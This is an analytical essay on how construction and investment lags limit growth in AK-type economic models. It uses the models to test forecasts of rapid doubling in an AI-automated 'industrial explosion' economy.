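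They contrast this with the "fixed" projects in Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's business-cycle model. Starting a fixed project commits its owner to a schedule of payments, and spending more later can't enlarge it. If owners pay evenly, growth follows g = ln(1 + aB)/B. Fixed projects seem to describe a factory better, because doubling the budget in the final week doesn't produce a second factory. Flexible projects may be closer to a road network or a training programme that can take in more money late in the build.

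At ordinary growth rates this choice hardly matters. In Bambi and colleagues' numerical example, capital returns 7.7% a year and households choose how much to save. With no lag, the economy would then grow at 3%. If projects last two years and investment is divided evenly among them, growth is 2.74%. If the flexible projects were replaced with fixed ones paid for evenly, growth would be about 2.73%.

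How the money is distributed matters more. With two-year projects, growth is 2.83% if investment goes mostly to projects near completion and about 2.5% if it all goes to new ones. With five-year projects, the figures are 2.78% and 2.04%. After a century, these gaps make the faster economy 37% richer in the first case and more than twice as rich in the second. When most of the money comes late, extending projects from two years to five lowers growth by only 0.05 percentage points.

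Spreading the investment also weakens the echoes that follow a sudden change, because machines ordered together no longer arrive together. In the same example, with two-year projects, deviations from the growth trend shrink at a rate of 1.79 a year if all the money goes to new projects and 2.96 a year if the economy divides it evenly over the build.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation

Erdil and Besiroglu use a lag that varies much more than this. In an appendix to their review of explosive growth, they let I be the flow of investment that becomes productive, and assume that it moves gradually towards the amount saved:

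dK/dt = I,
dI/dt = η(sAK − I).

The parameter η (eta) sets the speed of adjustment. If savings stayed constant, I would cover half the remaining distance in ln 2/η years. They call 1/η the characteristic time scale of investment delays. In steady growth I = gK, and the second equation becomes g² + ηg − ηa = 0, where a = sA as before. Its positive solution is

g = (η/2)·(√(1 + 4a/η) − 1).

This model is equivalent to one in which each dollar becomes productive after a random lag τ. A dollar that isn't yet productive always has the same chance of becoming productive within the next day, however much time has already passed. The lags then follow an exponential distribution with mean T = 1/η, for which E[e^(−gτ)] = 1/(1 + gT). Putting that into the rule for varying lags gives g(1 + gT) = a, the same quadratic.

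Erdil and Besiroglu first argue that the lag has little effect unless η is far smaller than 4a. Since s and 4 are plain numbers, they use A as a rough guide to 4a and set it at 2/3 per year, so lags would matter substantially only if 1/η were much longer than 18 months. They then accept that 1/η is probably a few years, so delays would reduce growth by some constant factor. When 1/η equals 1/(sA), the factor is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. They consider this reduction small compared with the uncertainty about A and s, and conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored", perhaps with more conservative values for the other parameters.

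This is a fair conclusion for their question of whether automation could speed up growth about tenfold. In their model, a tenfold error in the cost of an artificial worker changes A by a factor of five, which matters far more than a factor of 0.62. But a 38% reduction can still decide whether growth reaches their 30% threshold. At $15,000 per worker and a saving rate of 20%, their model grows at 30% a year with no lag. (This implies that A is about 1.5 per year. The figure of 2/3 is its reciprocal, so it may be a slip.) An exponential lag with a mean of two years reduces growth to 21%, and getting back to 30% would take a saving rate of 32%. With a fixed lag of two years, growth is 20% and the required saving rate is 36%.

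In this example most of the reduction comes from the average length of the lag, and its shape makes little difference. The same is true of the machine economy, which grows at 11.3% with an exponential two-year lag and 11.0% with a fixed one. With no wear and aT = 1, growth is 0.62/T with the exponential lag and 0.57/T with the fixed lag. The shape matters much more at aT = 100, where the rates are 9.5/T and 3.4/T. If the average lag is one year, the economy then doubles every 27 days with the exponential lag and every 75 days with the fixed one.

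The exponential lag allows such fast growth because some of the investment matures almost immediately. With a mean lag of one year, 8% of the machines arrive within a month of payment. These early arrivals matter little in a slow economy, but at a growth rate of 9.5 a year, output more than doubles in a month, so the orders placed in the past month exceed all earlier orders combined. Of the machines arriving on any given day, 58% were ordered less than a month before. The economy grows mainly through the few machines that take almost no time to build, so the average lag is a poor guide to its growth rate.

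For large aT, the growth rate with an exponential lag is roughly √(a/T), so multiplying a by 100 makes growth about ten times faster. With a fixed lag, the same change adds at most (ln 100)/T, or about 4.6/T, to the growth rate. The exponential form is therefore a poor test of whether construction time limits very fast growth, since it leaves out most of the limit. It also produces no echoes, because echoes require complex solutions and the quadratic's only other solution is a negative real number.

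### From an exponential lag to a fixed one

We can get from one case to the other by dividing the build into stages. Suppose a project must pass through n stages in sequence, such as design, foundations, structure and installation, and each stage has its own exponential waiting time with mean T/n. If the stages are independent, their averages multiply, so E[e^(−gτ)] = (1 + gT/n)^(−n), and the growth rate satisfies

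g·(1 + gT/n)^n = a.

As n increases, (1 + gT/n)^n approaches e^(gT), so the equation approaches the one for a fixed lag. The total wait follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of T/√n, so it becomes more predictable with more stages. The gamma distribution is also common in epidemic models, partly because it leads to a simple formula, as *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* explains.

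The table gives growth rates in units of 1/T.

| Stages | Standard deviation of the lag | Growth at aT = 1 | Growth at aT = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 1.00 T | 0.618 | 9.51 |
| 2 | 0.71 T | 0.594 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 T | 0.581 | 4.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 T | 0.573 | 3.85 |
| 100 | 0.10 T | 0.568 | 3.43 |
| Fixed lag | 0 | 0.567 | 3.39 |

Published models often use very few stages, because each one adds another differential equation. Guerrini and colleagues use one and two stages in their growth-cycle model, where they replace the delay with a short series of ordinary differential equations, a method called the linear chain trick. This simplification is sensible at ordinary growth rates, but at aT = 100, two stages still give a growth rate 80% above the one for a fixed lag.

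These comparisons also assume that an early machine can do the work of a late one. This is reasonable if the machines are identical and their lags vary by chance, such as with weather or suppliers. It is less reasonable if the early machines are computers and the late ones are the power stations that run them, because the economy then can't grow on its fastest-built capital alone.

Even with interchangeable machines, a minimum build time removes much of the advantage of variation. If every machine takes at least τ₀ years, then E[e^(−gτ)] can't exceed e^(−gτ₀), so the economy can't grow faster than it would with a fixed lag of τ₀. Suppose a = 100 and every machine takes three months plus an exponentially distributed wait averaging nine more. The average lag is still one year, but growth falls from 9.5 to 5.3 a year, and the doubling time rises from 27 days to 48. At a = 1, the same three-month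 minimum lowers growth only from 0.62 to 0.60.

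## Latency and throughput: what more parallel projects can change

A contractor that opens ten factories a year may still take two years to build each one. Its latency, the time one project takes from start to finish, is two years. Its throughput, the number of projects it completes per unit of time, is ten factories a year. With enough crews and customers, it could open twenty a year and still take two years to build each one. A long build time therefore doesn't rule out fast growth by itself, though it can still slow growth when many projects run at once.

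### Little's law

Unfinished work links the two quantities:

work in progress = throughput × latency.

The contractor has 20 factories under construction on average. This number equals the average rate at which it starts factories multiplied by the average time each takes to build. Little (1961) proved this relation for queues in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, and it is now called Little's law.

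*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little 2011) gives a shorter proof that also works for the contractor. If the contractor builds 100 factories in ten years, with no sites open at the beginning or the end, and each factory takes two years, the total is 200 factory-years of construction. Dividing by 100 factories gives the latency, two years, and dividing by ten years gives the average number under construction, 20. The law holds because each factory, while it is unfinished, adds to both the count of open sites and its own waiting time. The factories don't have to finish in the order they started.

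By Little's law, the contractor needs 40 open sites to open 20 factories a year at the same latency. If it has crews for only 20 sites, it has to halve the build time. If it starts 20 a year without doing either, unfinished factories pile up and each takes longer. Little describes a load test in which a computer server failed in this way. Response times rose slowly as requests came in faster, then climbed steeply, and beyond about 18 requests a second the server essentially dropped the rest. Little's explanation is that tracking a long queue used up memory and time that the server needed to process requests.

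### How much capital is unfinished

Unlike the contractor, whose workload is steady, a growing economy always starts more projects than it finishes. The 1961 proof assumed a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, so counting the projects in progress directly is safer here.

Suppose again that every machine starts work T years after its owner pays for it, and that nothing wears out. Every machine that will be working T years from now is either working today or already in the pipeline. Working capital and the pipeline therefore add up to K·e^(gT), the working stock T years ahead. Working capital is K, so the pipeline's share of the total is

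1 − e^(−gT).

When the doubling time equals the lag, this share is half. If the economy doubles twice during one lag, it is three-quarters. At 3% growth and a two-year lag, it is only 6%.

Applying Little's law with current rates would give the wrong size for the pipeline. An economy with 1,000 working machines and a doubling time equal to its lag also has 1,000 machines in the pipeline. Multiplying the rate at which machines start work by the lag gives 693, which is too low because orders have grown since owners ordered today's new machines. Multiplying the rate of new orders by the lag gives 1,386, which is too high because owners ordered most of the machines in the pipeline when the order rate was lower.

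The pipeline share is also the fraction by which the lag reduces growth, because only working capital produces anything.

Wear makes the pipeline larger because the pipeline must also hold replacements. In the earlier sections' machine economy, with a two-year lag and 5% depreciation, the formula gives a pipeline share of 20%, but the actual share is 26%. Paying in instalments makes the pipeline smaller in money terms. If owners pay evenly over a build that lasts one doubling time, half of all machines are still under construction, but they account for only 31% of the money invested.

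### Three places for a long delay

The effect of a delay on growth depends on where it occurs. Suppose each working machine pays for 0.693 new machines a year and nothing wears out, so the economy doubles every year if there is no delay. The table shows the effect of adding a two-year delay in different places, starting from one unit of working capital.

| Where the two-year delay falls | Doubling time | Capital after 10 years | Capital after 20 years |
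|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 year | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Once, before growth begins | 1 year | 256 | 262,144 |
| On a consumer product | 1 year | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| On every new machine | 2 years | 32 | 1,024 |

A one-off wait leaves the economy permanently two years behind, with a quarter of the capital it would otherwise have had, both after ten years and after twenty. Designing the first robot factory could cause such a wait, as could shifting an existing economy towards the industries that make capital. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder notes that the United States has too many services and consumer goods, relative to mining and heavy manufacturing, for the fastest possible growth. In the second part, his model economy changes its composition within a few years.

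A delay on a product outside the reinvestment loop reduces the supply of that product but doesn't slow the growth of capital. Suppose drug companies spend a fixed share of the economy's output on new drugs, and every drug needs a ten-year trial. This year's approvals then depend on the size of the economy ten years ago. If the economy doubles every year, approvals are 1/1,024 of what they would be without trials, and 99.9% of all the drugs that ever entered a trial are still in one. Approvals still double every year, though, and so does the number of machines, because robots can build more robots without the drugs.

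A delay inside the loop applies to every new machine, including those bought with the earnings of earlier machines, so its effect compounds. The economy in the last row of the table falls further behind every year.

The same procedure can fall in more than one of these places. If a government takes three years to pass a law allowing robot-run factories, that is a one-off wait. If every factory needs its own three-year permit, the permit is inside the loop, but how much it slows growth depends on how much money it ties up. Firms can apply years before they have the funds to build, as long as they can predict what they will want. Suppose an application costs 1% of the project and goes in three years before construction starts. In an economy that doubles every year, spending that 1% early is equivalent to spending 8% on the first day of construction. A three-year wait after construction would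 multiply the effective cost of the whole project by eight.

### Doubling faster than the build time

One tempting inference from a delay inside the loop is that if building takes T years, nothing can double in less than T years. With a fixed lag and no wear, doubling in exactly T years means gT = ln 2. The characteristic equation then gives

aT = gT·e^(gT) = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

Above that value, the economy doubles in less than one lag. With a one-year lag, this happens when a machine's output covers the cost of a replacement in under 263 days. When owners pay evenly over the build, the threshold is aB = 1, as the previous section showed.

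For example, with a one-year lag and a = 5.5, the doubling time is six months. For every 1,000 machines at work, another 3,000 are in the pipeline. Of these, 1,000 start work in the next six months and 2,000 in the six months after that. The working stock grows from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in a year, even though each machine spends that full year in the pipeline.

Binder's calculations for an automated American economy include a similar case, in which buildings and other structures have a two-year lag and equipment has none. Growth is then 0.49 a year, and the economy doubles in about 17 months. Without the lag, it would double in under 11 months.

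The bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in a rich medium, although it takes about 40 minutes to copy its chromosome. It does this by starting new rounds of copying before earlier ones finish, so a newborn cell inherits a chromosome that is already partly copied for the next division. The latency of each round is still 40 minutes, but each cell line completes a round every 20 minutes.

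Fruit flies double in less than a generation because each leaves many offspring. If each female has 100 surviving daughters and a generation takes two weeks, the population multiplies by 100 every two weeks, so it doubles about every 2.1 days. With only two daughters each, doubling would take two weeks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, cites flies that can double in days and rats that can double in about six weeks. A female rat takes longer than six weeks to grow up and raise her first litter, so rats also double in less than a generation.

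As in the earlier crop example, halving the generation time would double the growth rate, so the fly population would double every 1.05 days. If each female had 1,000 daughters instead of 100, the doubling time would fall only to 1.4 days.

### Why more projects don't remove the lag

An economy also cannot keep adding parallel projects until the lag stops mattering. An automated economy has to produce its own materials, and only its finished capital can do so, whereas bacteria and flies take most of theirs ready-made from their surroundings.

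Opening more sites on the same budget slows growth. Suppose builds take one year, owners spread their payments evenly over the build, and each working machine pays for one new machine a year, so the economy doubles every year. If the economy instead runs twice as many projects at once and spends half as much per year on each, every project takes two years and the money completes no more machines than before. Growth falls from 0.69 to ln(3)/2, or 0.55 a year, and the doubling time rises to 15 months. If it ran half as many projects and built each in six months, it would double in about ten months, provided faster building cost no more.

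More sites speed up growth only when a shortage of sites or crews is holding back projects that the economy could already pay for.

### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought's note describes an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It outlines three expected stages: AI directing human workers, then fully autonomous factories, then nanotechnology. Its two estimates of the doubling time, both about a year, are for the start of the second stage, when AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies but physical technology is the same as today's. The note describes itself as rough, and at one point it widens the range to "a few years".

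The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. The note cites the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and puts American manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.6 billion and its physical capital at $5.4 billion. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions, because American manufacturing employs roughly 13 million people, and $2.6 billion would be only $200 of output per worker for the year. The ratio is 0.48 a year either way, so manufacturing capital produces its own value in about 25 months.

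Forethought then reduces this time, because AI could run factories two to four times as productively. It estimates that labour makes up roughly half of total costs but makes no deduction for it, arguing that robot factories could run day and night. It calls construction time a small factor.

This method treats the time capital takes to pay for itself as the doubling time. With no lag, continuous reinvestment would double the stock in 69% of that time, or about 17 months for the manufacturing ratio. The doubling time equals the payback time when owners pay evenly over a build that lasts as long as the payback time. The 25-month figure therefore implies a build time of about two years, although the note doesn't present it that way. When higher productivity shortens the payback time, the method implicitly shortens the build time too. The table compares this method with a calculation that assumes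 fixed build times, even payments and no wear.

| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Payback time, used as doubling time | Doubling time with one-year builds | Doubling time with two-year builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (manufacturing today) | 25 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 0.96 (twice as productive) | 12 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 1.93 (four times as productive) | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |

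The estimate of about a year holds up reasonably well. Even with two-year builds, it requires productivity to rise between two and four times, which is the range Forethought assumes. Wear of 10% a year would lengthen the doubling time in the middle case with one-year builds from 12 months to 14. The reinvestment assumption is a larger concern, because the calculation puts all the value added into new capital and leaves nothing for people to consume.

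The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because a robot would work day and night, and by two because it would work as well as the most productive people, which gives $240,000 a year. At about $100,000 per robot, the payback time is five months.

Forethought considers the five-month estimate too short. The price of a robot today includes the use of an existing factory, whose owner may spread its cost over ten years. Doubling the robot population every year would require a second set of factories within the year, so owners would have to recover that cost about ten times as fast. Building quickly also costs more. These adjustments raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI thinking could replace perhaps half the cost of making a robot, which brings the estimate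 back to about a year or less. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

### Does doubling in five months need factories built in weeks?

One of Forethought's reasons for rejecting the five-month figure is that new factories "would need to be built in weeks", about 50 times faster than now. That doesn't follow from the doubling time alone. Doubling every five months is a growth rate of 1.66 a year. With one-year builds and even payments, the required value of a is

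a = e^1.66 − 1 ≈ 4.3.

Capital would have to reproduce its own cost 4.3 times a year, or once every 85 days. If owners paid everything at the start of the build, it would have to do so 8.8 times a year. The longest build time that allows a five-month doubling depends on a. The table lists these build times for even payments and no wear.

| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Longest build time for a five-month doubling |
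|---|---|
| 1.66 | None: machines must start work at once |
| 1.93 | 9 weeks |
| 2.4 | 5 months |
| 4.3 | 1 year |
| 13.4 | 2 years |

The robot that pays for itself in five months has a = 2.4, so five-month construction times would be fast enough. If a is 1.93, the most optimistic manufacturing figure, factories would indeed have to be built in weeks. The note may assume that each round of robots has to wait for a new factory, which then needs most of the five months to make them. Overlapping projects remove the need for such rounds, but only if capital is productive enough to fund the projects.

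A value of 4.3 is almost nine times the present manufacturing ratio, so doubling in five months is still a demanding target. Forethought's point about the cost of new factories is the better objection, because that cost lowers *a* directly. Nevertheless, the third part of Binder's series, which allows for changes in production methods, puts the economy's maximum self-reproduction rate at 1 to 2 a year. That corresponds to doubling times of four to eight months, a range that includes the five-month target.

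The lag matters more to another of Forethought's claims, that the growth rate will double if robots become twice as easy to make. This is true if "easy" covers build time as well as cost. If only the cost halves, the growth rate rises by less. With one-year builds and even payments, an economy that starts with a = 1 doubles in 12 months. Halving the cost once cuts the doubling time to 7.6 months, a second halving cuts it to 5.2, and a third to 3.8. After ten halvings, the doubling time is about five weeks, whereas it would be under nine hours if the growth rate had doubled each time.

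Forethought uses this assumption to argue that doubling times could fall to days or hours before robots reach the limit of the Earth's energy supply. It bases the argument on experience curves, which measure how far costs fall as production grows, not whether construction gets faster at the same rate. Smaller machines might well be quicker to build, which is one of the note's reasons for expecting faster replication. Doubling every week with one-year builds would require capital to reproduce its cost about 4.5 million billion times a year. With one-month builds the figure is about 230, so weekly doubling would have to come almost entirely from shorter builds.

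### Delays in the debate over explosive growth

*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 conversation between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu about whether AI would cause explosive growth, meaning growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65% once AI does the vast majority of human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. They also discussed time constraints. They rarely mentioned factory construction, but several of their examples involved waiting.

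Clancy observes that crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and drug companies need trials before they can sell new drugs. In a fully automated economy, these delays mostly affect products outside the reinvestment loop. Planning permission for new buildings, another of his examples, also causes delays inside the loop, because factories need permission too. He also notes that people have only so many hours a day for films and games, which is a fixed quantity rather than a delay.

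Clancy expects many small obstacles to add up, and slow sectors to become a larger share of the economy as the fast ones get cheap. He doesn't claim that any one obstacle sets a minimum doubling time. The shift toward slow sectors could reduce measured growth even if those sectors were outside the loop. But for the shift to happen, the slow sectors must also be hard to expand, because a sector with only a fixed delay can still grow its output as fast as everything else.

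Clancy's rocket tests are a harder case, because engineers learn from one launch before designing the next. Besiroglu replies that they could launch tens or hundreds of designs at about the same time. Suppose a test takes a year and engineers need to find which of 1,024 settings is the highest an engine can survive. Testing one engine a year and halving the range each time takes ten years and ten engines. Testing 31 at once cuts the range to 1/32 of its size, so the search takes two years and 62 engines. Testing 1,023 at once takes one year. Parallel work reduces the number of rounds, but the number of engines needed rises rapidly and each round still takes a year.

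Besiroglu accepts that running projects in parallel could be wasteful, but argues that a richer economy would pay for it. His argument is about research, though, and doesn't apply to a factory, which has to be complete before it can produce. At the end of the conversation, he lists "delays in investment" among the considerations the two speakers haven't explored. Those are the delays most likely to lower the growth rate of an automated economy.

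Clancy also compares innovation to an assembly line on which the slowest worker sets the pace. He argues that if machines take over half the tasks, progress speeds up only when the displaced people move to the remaining tasks. This is true of throughput. Suppose an invention passes through ten stages of a month each, with one team per stage. The line completes one invention a month, and still does so after machines make five of the stages instantaneous, but each invention now takes five months instead of ten. If every invention has to build on the one before, work on the next can't start until the last is complete, so progress doubles in speed even though nobody has moved. Whether latency or throughput limits research therefore depends on how much each discovery relies on earlier ones.

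Other sceptical arguments don't depend on delays, so faster construction wouldn't answer them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that research has diminishing returns, that increasing returns in one sector may not add up across the whole economy, and that consumers' wants are limited. It also says that current institutions can't support the "economic throughput" that explosive growth would require.

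A growth limit that seems to come from build time can also come from productivity. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* notes that solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. It argues that if they were the only source of electricity, an economy that used as much electricity per unit of output as today's couldn't grow by more than 100% a year. That one year is an energy payback time (a = 1), so the growth limit also depends on how long panels take to make and install. With no delay, the limit is 172% a year. If a panel takes a year and uses energy evenly over that time, the limit is 100%. If all the energy is used a year before the panel starts working, the limit is 76%. Each figure assumes that all the electricity goes into making more panels.

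Two predictions are already close to the limit that the post describes as far above any predicted growth rate. Forethought estimates about a year per doubling, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) claims that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Forethought expects robots to multiply more slowly than AI systems for two reasons. First, companies could run millions of copies of a new AI model at once but would need years to produce millions of robots. Much of that time goes to building up from a small starting stock, which an economy does only once. Second, a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. That delay is part of the reinvestment loop, so it recurs with each new factory. Chip plants may be similar, since a comment on the first part of Binder's series suggests that doubling advanced chip production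 every year could be difficult.

Binder makes the strongest claim about delays inside the loop. He argues that, with full automation, no combination of resource constraints and construction lags could bring growth down to the few percentage points that most economists expect AI to add. The single-lag equation supports the part of his claim about lags. He calculates a growth rate of 0.79 a year with factories running around the clock, all output reinvested and no lag beyond the ordinary cost of finance. If that is the zero-lag rate, a fixed lag would have to last about 109 years to reduce growth to 3% a year, but a lag of a little over four years would keep growth below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

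## Saving, interest and the best attainable growth path

Binder gets a growth rate of 0.79 a year by assuming that the economy reinvests everything it produces. People who also value consumption would reinvest less, and how much less depends on the return on a new machine. A lag lowers that return, so it slows growth both by delaying new capital and by giving people less reason to pay for it.

### The return on a new machine

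Suppose someone spends one unit of output on a machine today. The machine starts work after T years and then produces A units a year, less whatever it loses to wear at rate δ. Its internal rate of return, r, is the interest rate at which those future earnings are worth exactly what the machine cost:

∫_T^∞ A·e^(−δ(t−T))·e^(−rt) dt = 1.

Working out the integral gives A·e^(−rT)/(r + δ) = 1, or

r + δ = A·e^(−rT).

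This is the characteristic equation for growth with a = A, which means a saving rate of 100%. An economy that reinvests everything therefore grows at the rate of return on its machines. That rate is the simplest case of the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest balanced growth a set of production methods allows.

The two rates are equal because of how unfinished machines gain value. A machine is worth 1 when its owner pays for it, and its value rises at rate r during the lag, so it is worth e^(rT) on the day it starts work. With A = 1, a one-year lag and no wear, r is 0.567 and a new working machine is worth 1.76 times its cost. Let V be the total value of all machines, working and unfinished, and let C be consumption. Then

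dV/dt = rV − C.

The economy's wealth behaves like a bank account that pays interest at rate r and from which people withdraw C. If they withdraw nothing, the balance grows at r.

Fabbri and colleagues therefore also interpret their maximum growth rate as the economy's real interest rate. Bambi and colleagues likewise replaced "maximum capital reproduction rate" with "real interest rate" in the abstract of the 2012 version of their paper.

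### How fast people would choose to grow

Economists usually describe the choice between present and future consumption with two numbers. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which people value consumption less because it comes later. The other, σ (sigma), measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. Someone who consumes c values an extra unit at c^(−σ), so with σ = 2, doubling their consumption makes an extra unit worth a quarter as much.

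Giving up one unit of consumption now pays for e^(rh) units h years later. This is possible even if h is shorter than the lag, because people can order more machines now and fewer later. On the best path, no such shift makes anyone better off, so

c(t)^(−σ) = e^((r−ρ)h)·c(t+h)^(−σ),

and consumption grows at

g = (r − ρ)/σ.

In steady growth, capital and output also grow at this rate, which is positive only if r is greater than ρ. Bambi and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that capital producing more than ρ a year would be enough for growth without a lag, but is not enough with one.

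Take A = 1, no wear, ρ = 0.02 and σ = 2. Without a lag, r is 1, so people choose growth of 0.49 a year and output doubles every 1.4 years. A one-year lag lowers r to 0.57 and growth to 0.27, and the doubling time rises to 2.5 years. From the growth equation, the saving rate that produces this growth is

s = g·e^(gT)/A,

or about 36%, compared with 49% without the lag. If people had gone on saving 49%, growth would have been 0.35. About two-thirds of the fall in growth therefore comes directly from the lag, and the rest comes from people's decision to save less.

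The saving rate of 36% counts only output as income. Wealth also grows because unfinished machines become more valuable as they approach completion. In this example, that gain equals 24% of output each year. If it is counted as both income and saving, the saving rate is 48%, almost the same as without a lag.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of A, with a one-year lag, no wear and the same preferences.

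| A (per year) | Growth with all output reinvested (r) | Growth people choose (g) | Saving rate | Doubling time at g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 37% | 19 years |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 36% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.86 | 20% | 10 months |
| 100 | 3.39 | 1.68 | 9% | 5 months |

In very productive economies, the chosen saving rate falls a long way. Without a lag, it would be close to 50% in each of the last three rows, because with σ = 2 people want consumption to grow about half as fast as it could. When the lag is long relative to the doubling time, growing at that rate takes much less than half of output, because slower growth also reduces the capital tied up in the pipeline.

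These results depend heavily on σ. At A = 1 with the one-year lag, σ = 1 gives a saving rate of 95% and a doubling time of 1.3 years, while σ = 4 gives 16% and 5.1 years. The discount rate hardly matters when returns are this high. Raising ρ from 2% to 4% adds about five weeks to the 2.5-year doubling time.

When σ is low, there may be no best path. The models require ρ to be greater than r(1 − σ), because otherwise people can always do better by postponing more consumption. With ρ = 0.02 and a return of 5%, σ must be above 0.6. At the example's return of 57%, it must be above about 0.96. A model of a fast-growing economy can therefore have no solution at a value of σ that works in a model of an ordinary one.

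The formula also assumes that everyone has the same preferences and the same income from capital. If a few owners, or a government competing with its rivals, controlled the machines, they might reinvest far more than the formula predicts, though growth still could not exceed the rate r.

### Halving saving doesn't halve growth

Since a = sA, the lag weakens the effect of saving on growth just as it weakens the effect of a. With A = T = 1 and no wear, cutting the saving rate from 100% to 50% lowers growth from 0.567 to 0.352, a fall of 38%. Without a lag, growth would fall by half. At A = 100, the same cut lowers growth by about 15%.

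Wear works in the opposite direction. In the machine economy, with A = 0.5, 5% depreciation and a two-year lag, halving the saving rate from 100% lowers growth by 45%. Without the lag, it would fall by 56%. (People with ρ = 0.02 and σ = 2 would save about 42% in that economy, close to the 40% assumed so far.)

A forecast that assumes full reinvestment is therefore less misleading than it looks. This also bears on Binder's doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output. But reinvesting less can still slow growth substantially. In the example with A = 1, moving from full reinvestment to the chosen saving rate of 36% lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.5.

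### Bambi's model

Bambi's 2008 paper combined these elements in an AK economy with a fixed lag, where people divide output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of their consumption over an unlimited future. The economy has no technical progress or population growth, so it grows only through reinvestment.

On the economy's single balanced growth path, capital, output and consumption grow at the same rate. An economy starts on that path only if its past investment grew at that rate and its capital stock matches. Otherwise, it approaches the path through oscillations. The 2006 working paper explains that these affect capital but not consumption, which grows steadily from the first day.

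On the best path, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/σ. With constant returns, r stays the same however much capital the economy has, so this growth rate is constant. If there are too many or too few machines in the pipeline, people adjust investment and leave consumption on its path.

In their 2012 paper, Bambi and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works out the best decision from any starting position, to find the rule people would follow to do this, and Fabbri and colleagues restate it. With no wear, people consume a constant fraction, 1 − g/r, of equivalent capital, which counts the pipeline as well as current output. In the example with A = 1, equivalent capital is 1.24 times current output and the fraction is 52%, so people consume 64% of output and save 36%.

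Installed machines have no use outside production, so people can stop buying new ones but can't turn old ones back into consumption. Following the rule is the best policy only if it never calls for negative investment or for investment greater than output. Fabbri and colleagues warn that this condition can be very difficult to check.

Bambi and colleagues dealt with part of this difficulty in the 2016 paper, where they let people withdraw money from unfinished projects. They identified a set of investment histories from which the smooth-consumption path is both possible and best, and derived an explicit formula for it. They also found that the economy returns to its trend more slowly under the spending patterns that slow growth most. The speed of return varies between patterns by up to 106% with two-year projects and up to 252% with five-year projects.

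### What the models were built to explain

Most of these papers are about fluctuations. In the abstract, Bambi presents the model as support for evidence that economies with lower average growth also have more volatile growth. In *On the Consequences of Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects* (2014), an early version of the 2016 paper, Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues argue that differences in how countries carry out projects help explain why their growth and its volatility differ.

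In a related model, the delay comes at the end of a machine's life. Boucekkine, Licandro and colleagues (2003), in *Vintage capital and the dynamics of the AK model*, study an AK economy with capital of different ages, where a burst of investment leads to another when the machines need replacing. They use these "replacement echoes" to help explain why investment and growth don't always move together in the short run. Taschereau-Dumouchel and Schaal (2025), in *Echoes and Delays*, study build and delivery lags in a network of industries that supply one another. They find that the lags make the effects of economic shocks last much longer, by amounts that vary greatly between industries.

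The question of whether lags cause lasting cycles came from models with diminishing returns. Asea and Zak (*Time-to-Build and Cycles*, 1999) analysed an economy with a production lag in which saving is a choice. They found a single steady state, which the economy approaches through oscillations, although for some parameter values it may instead cycle around the steady state indefinitely.

Collard, Licandro and Puch (2006), in *Time-to-Build Echoes*, disagree with Asea and Zak about how people in such an economy would save. They argue that investing means giving up consumption now for consumption after the lag, so the condition for the best path has to include future consumption, which Asea and Zak's condition omits. When Collard and colleagues include it, people's efforts to smooth consumption dampen the cycles.

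They simulate an economy that suddenly loses 5% of its capital. With a two-year lag, it recovers almost exactly as it would with no lag and doesn't oscillate. With a 20-year lag, investment rises at first, drops to 6% below its normal level by the time the first new machines start work, and then oscillates in shrinking swings. As with the Solow models, this gives little reason to expect visible cycles from ordinary build times.

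In the same study, when returns diminish, people add capital until its return falls to their discount rate, so in the long run r equals ρ whatever the lag is. The lag instead affects the amount of capital, as it can in the Solow model. A two-year lag lowers capital by 5% and consumption by less than 1%, while a 20-year lag lowers capital by 48% and consumption by 10%.

Whether a model treats time as discrete or continuous can also affect its conclusions about cycles. Bambi and Gori (2013), in *Unifying Time-to-Build Theory*, observe that discrete-time and continuous-time models differ in dimension, the amount of information needed to describe the economy's state. They propose a different way of converting the lag from one kind of model to the other. With their method, a continuous-time model begins to cycle at the same lag at which its discrete-time counterpart changes stability.

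### Smooth consumption in a fast economy

The formula for r holds at any growth rate, and so does the formula for g as long as a best path exists. The results about fluctuations are less general, because the examples in these papers have ordinary returns and growth rates.

In Collard and colleagues' economy, a burst of investment lowers the expected return on capital, which discourages further investment and helps the cycle die out. With constant returns, a burst doesn't lower the return. Keeping consumption smooth then makes echoes last longer than they would with a fixed saving rate, because investment has to absorb all of each rise or fall in output, including the part that consumption would otherwise absorb.

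With a one-year lag, no wear and the preferences used above, each crest at A = 1 is about 7% as large, relative to the trend, as the one before. A fixed saving rate of 36%, which gives the same long-run growth, would reduce this ratio to about 1%. At A = 10, the corresponding ratios are 82% and 10%.

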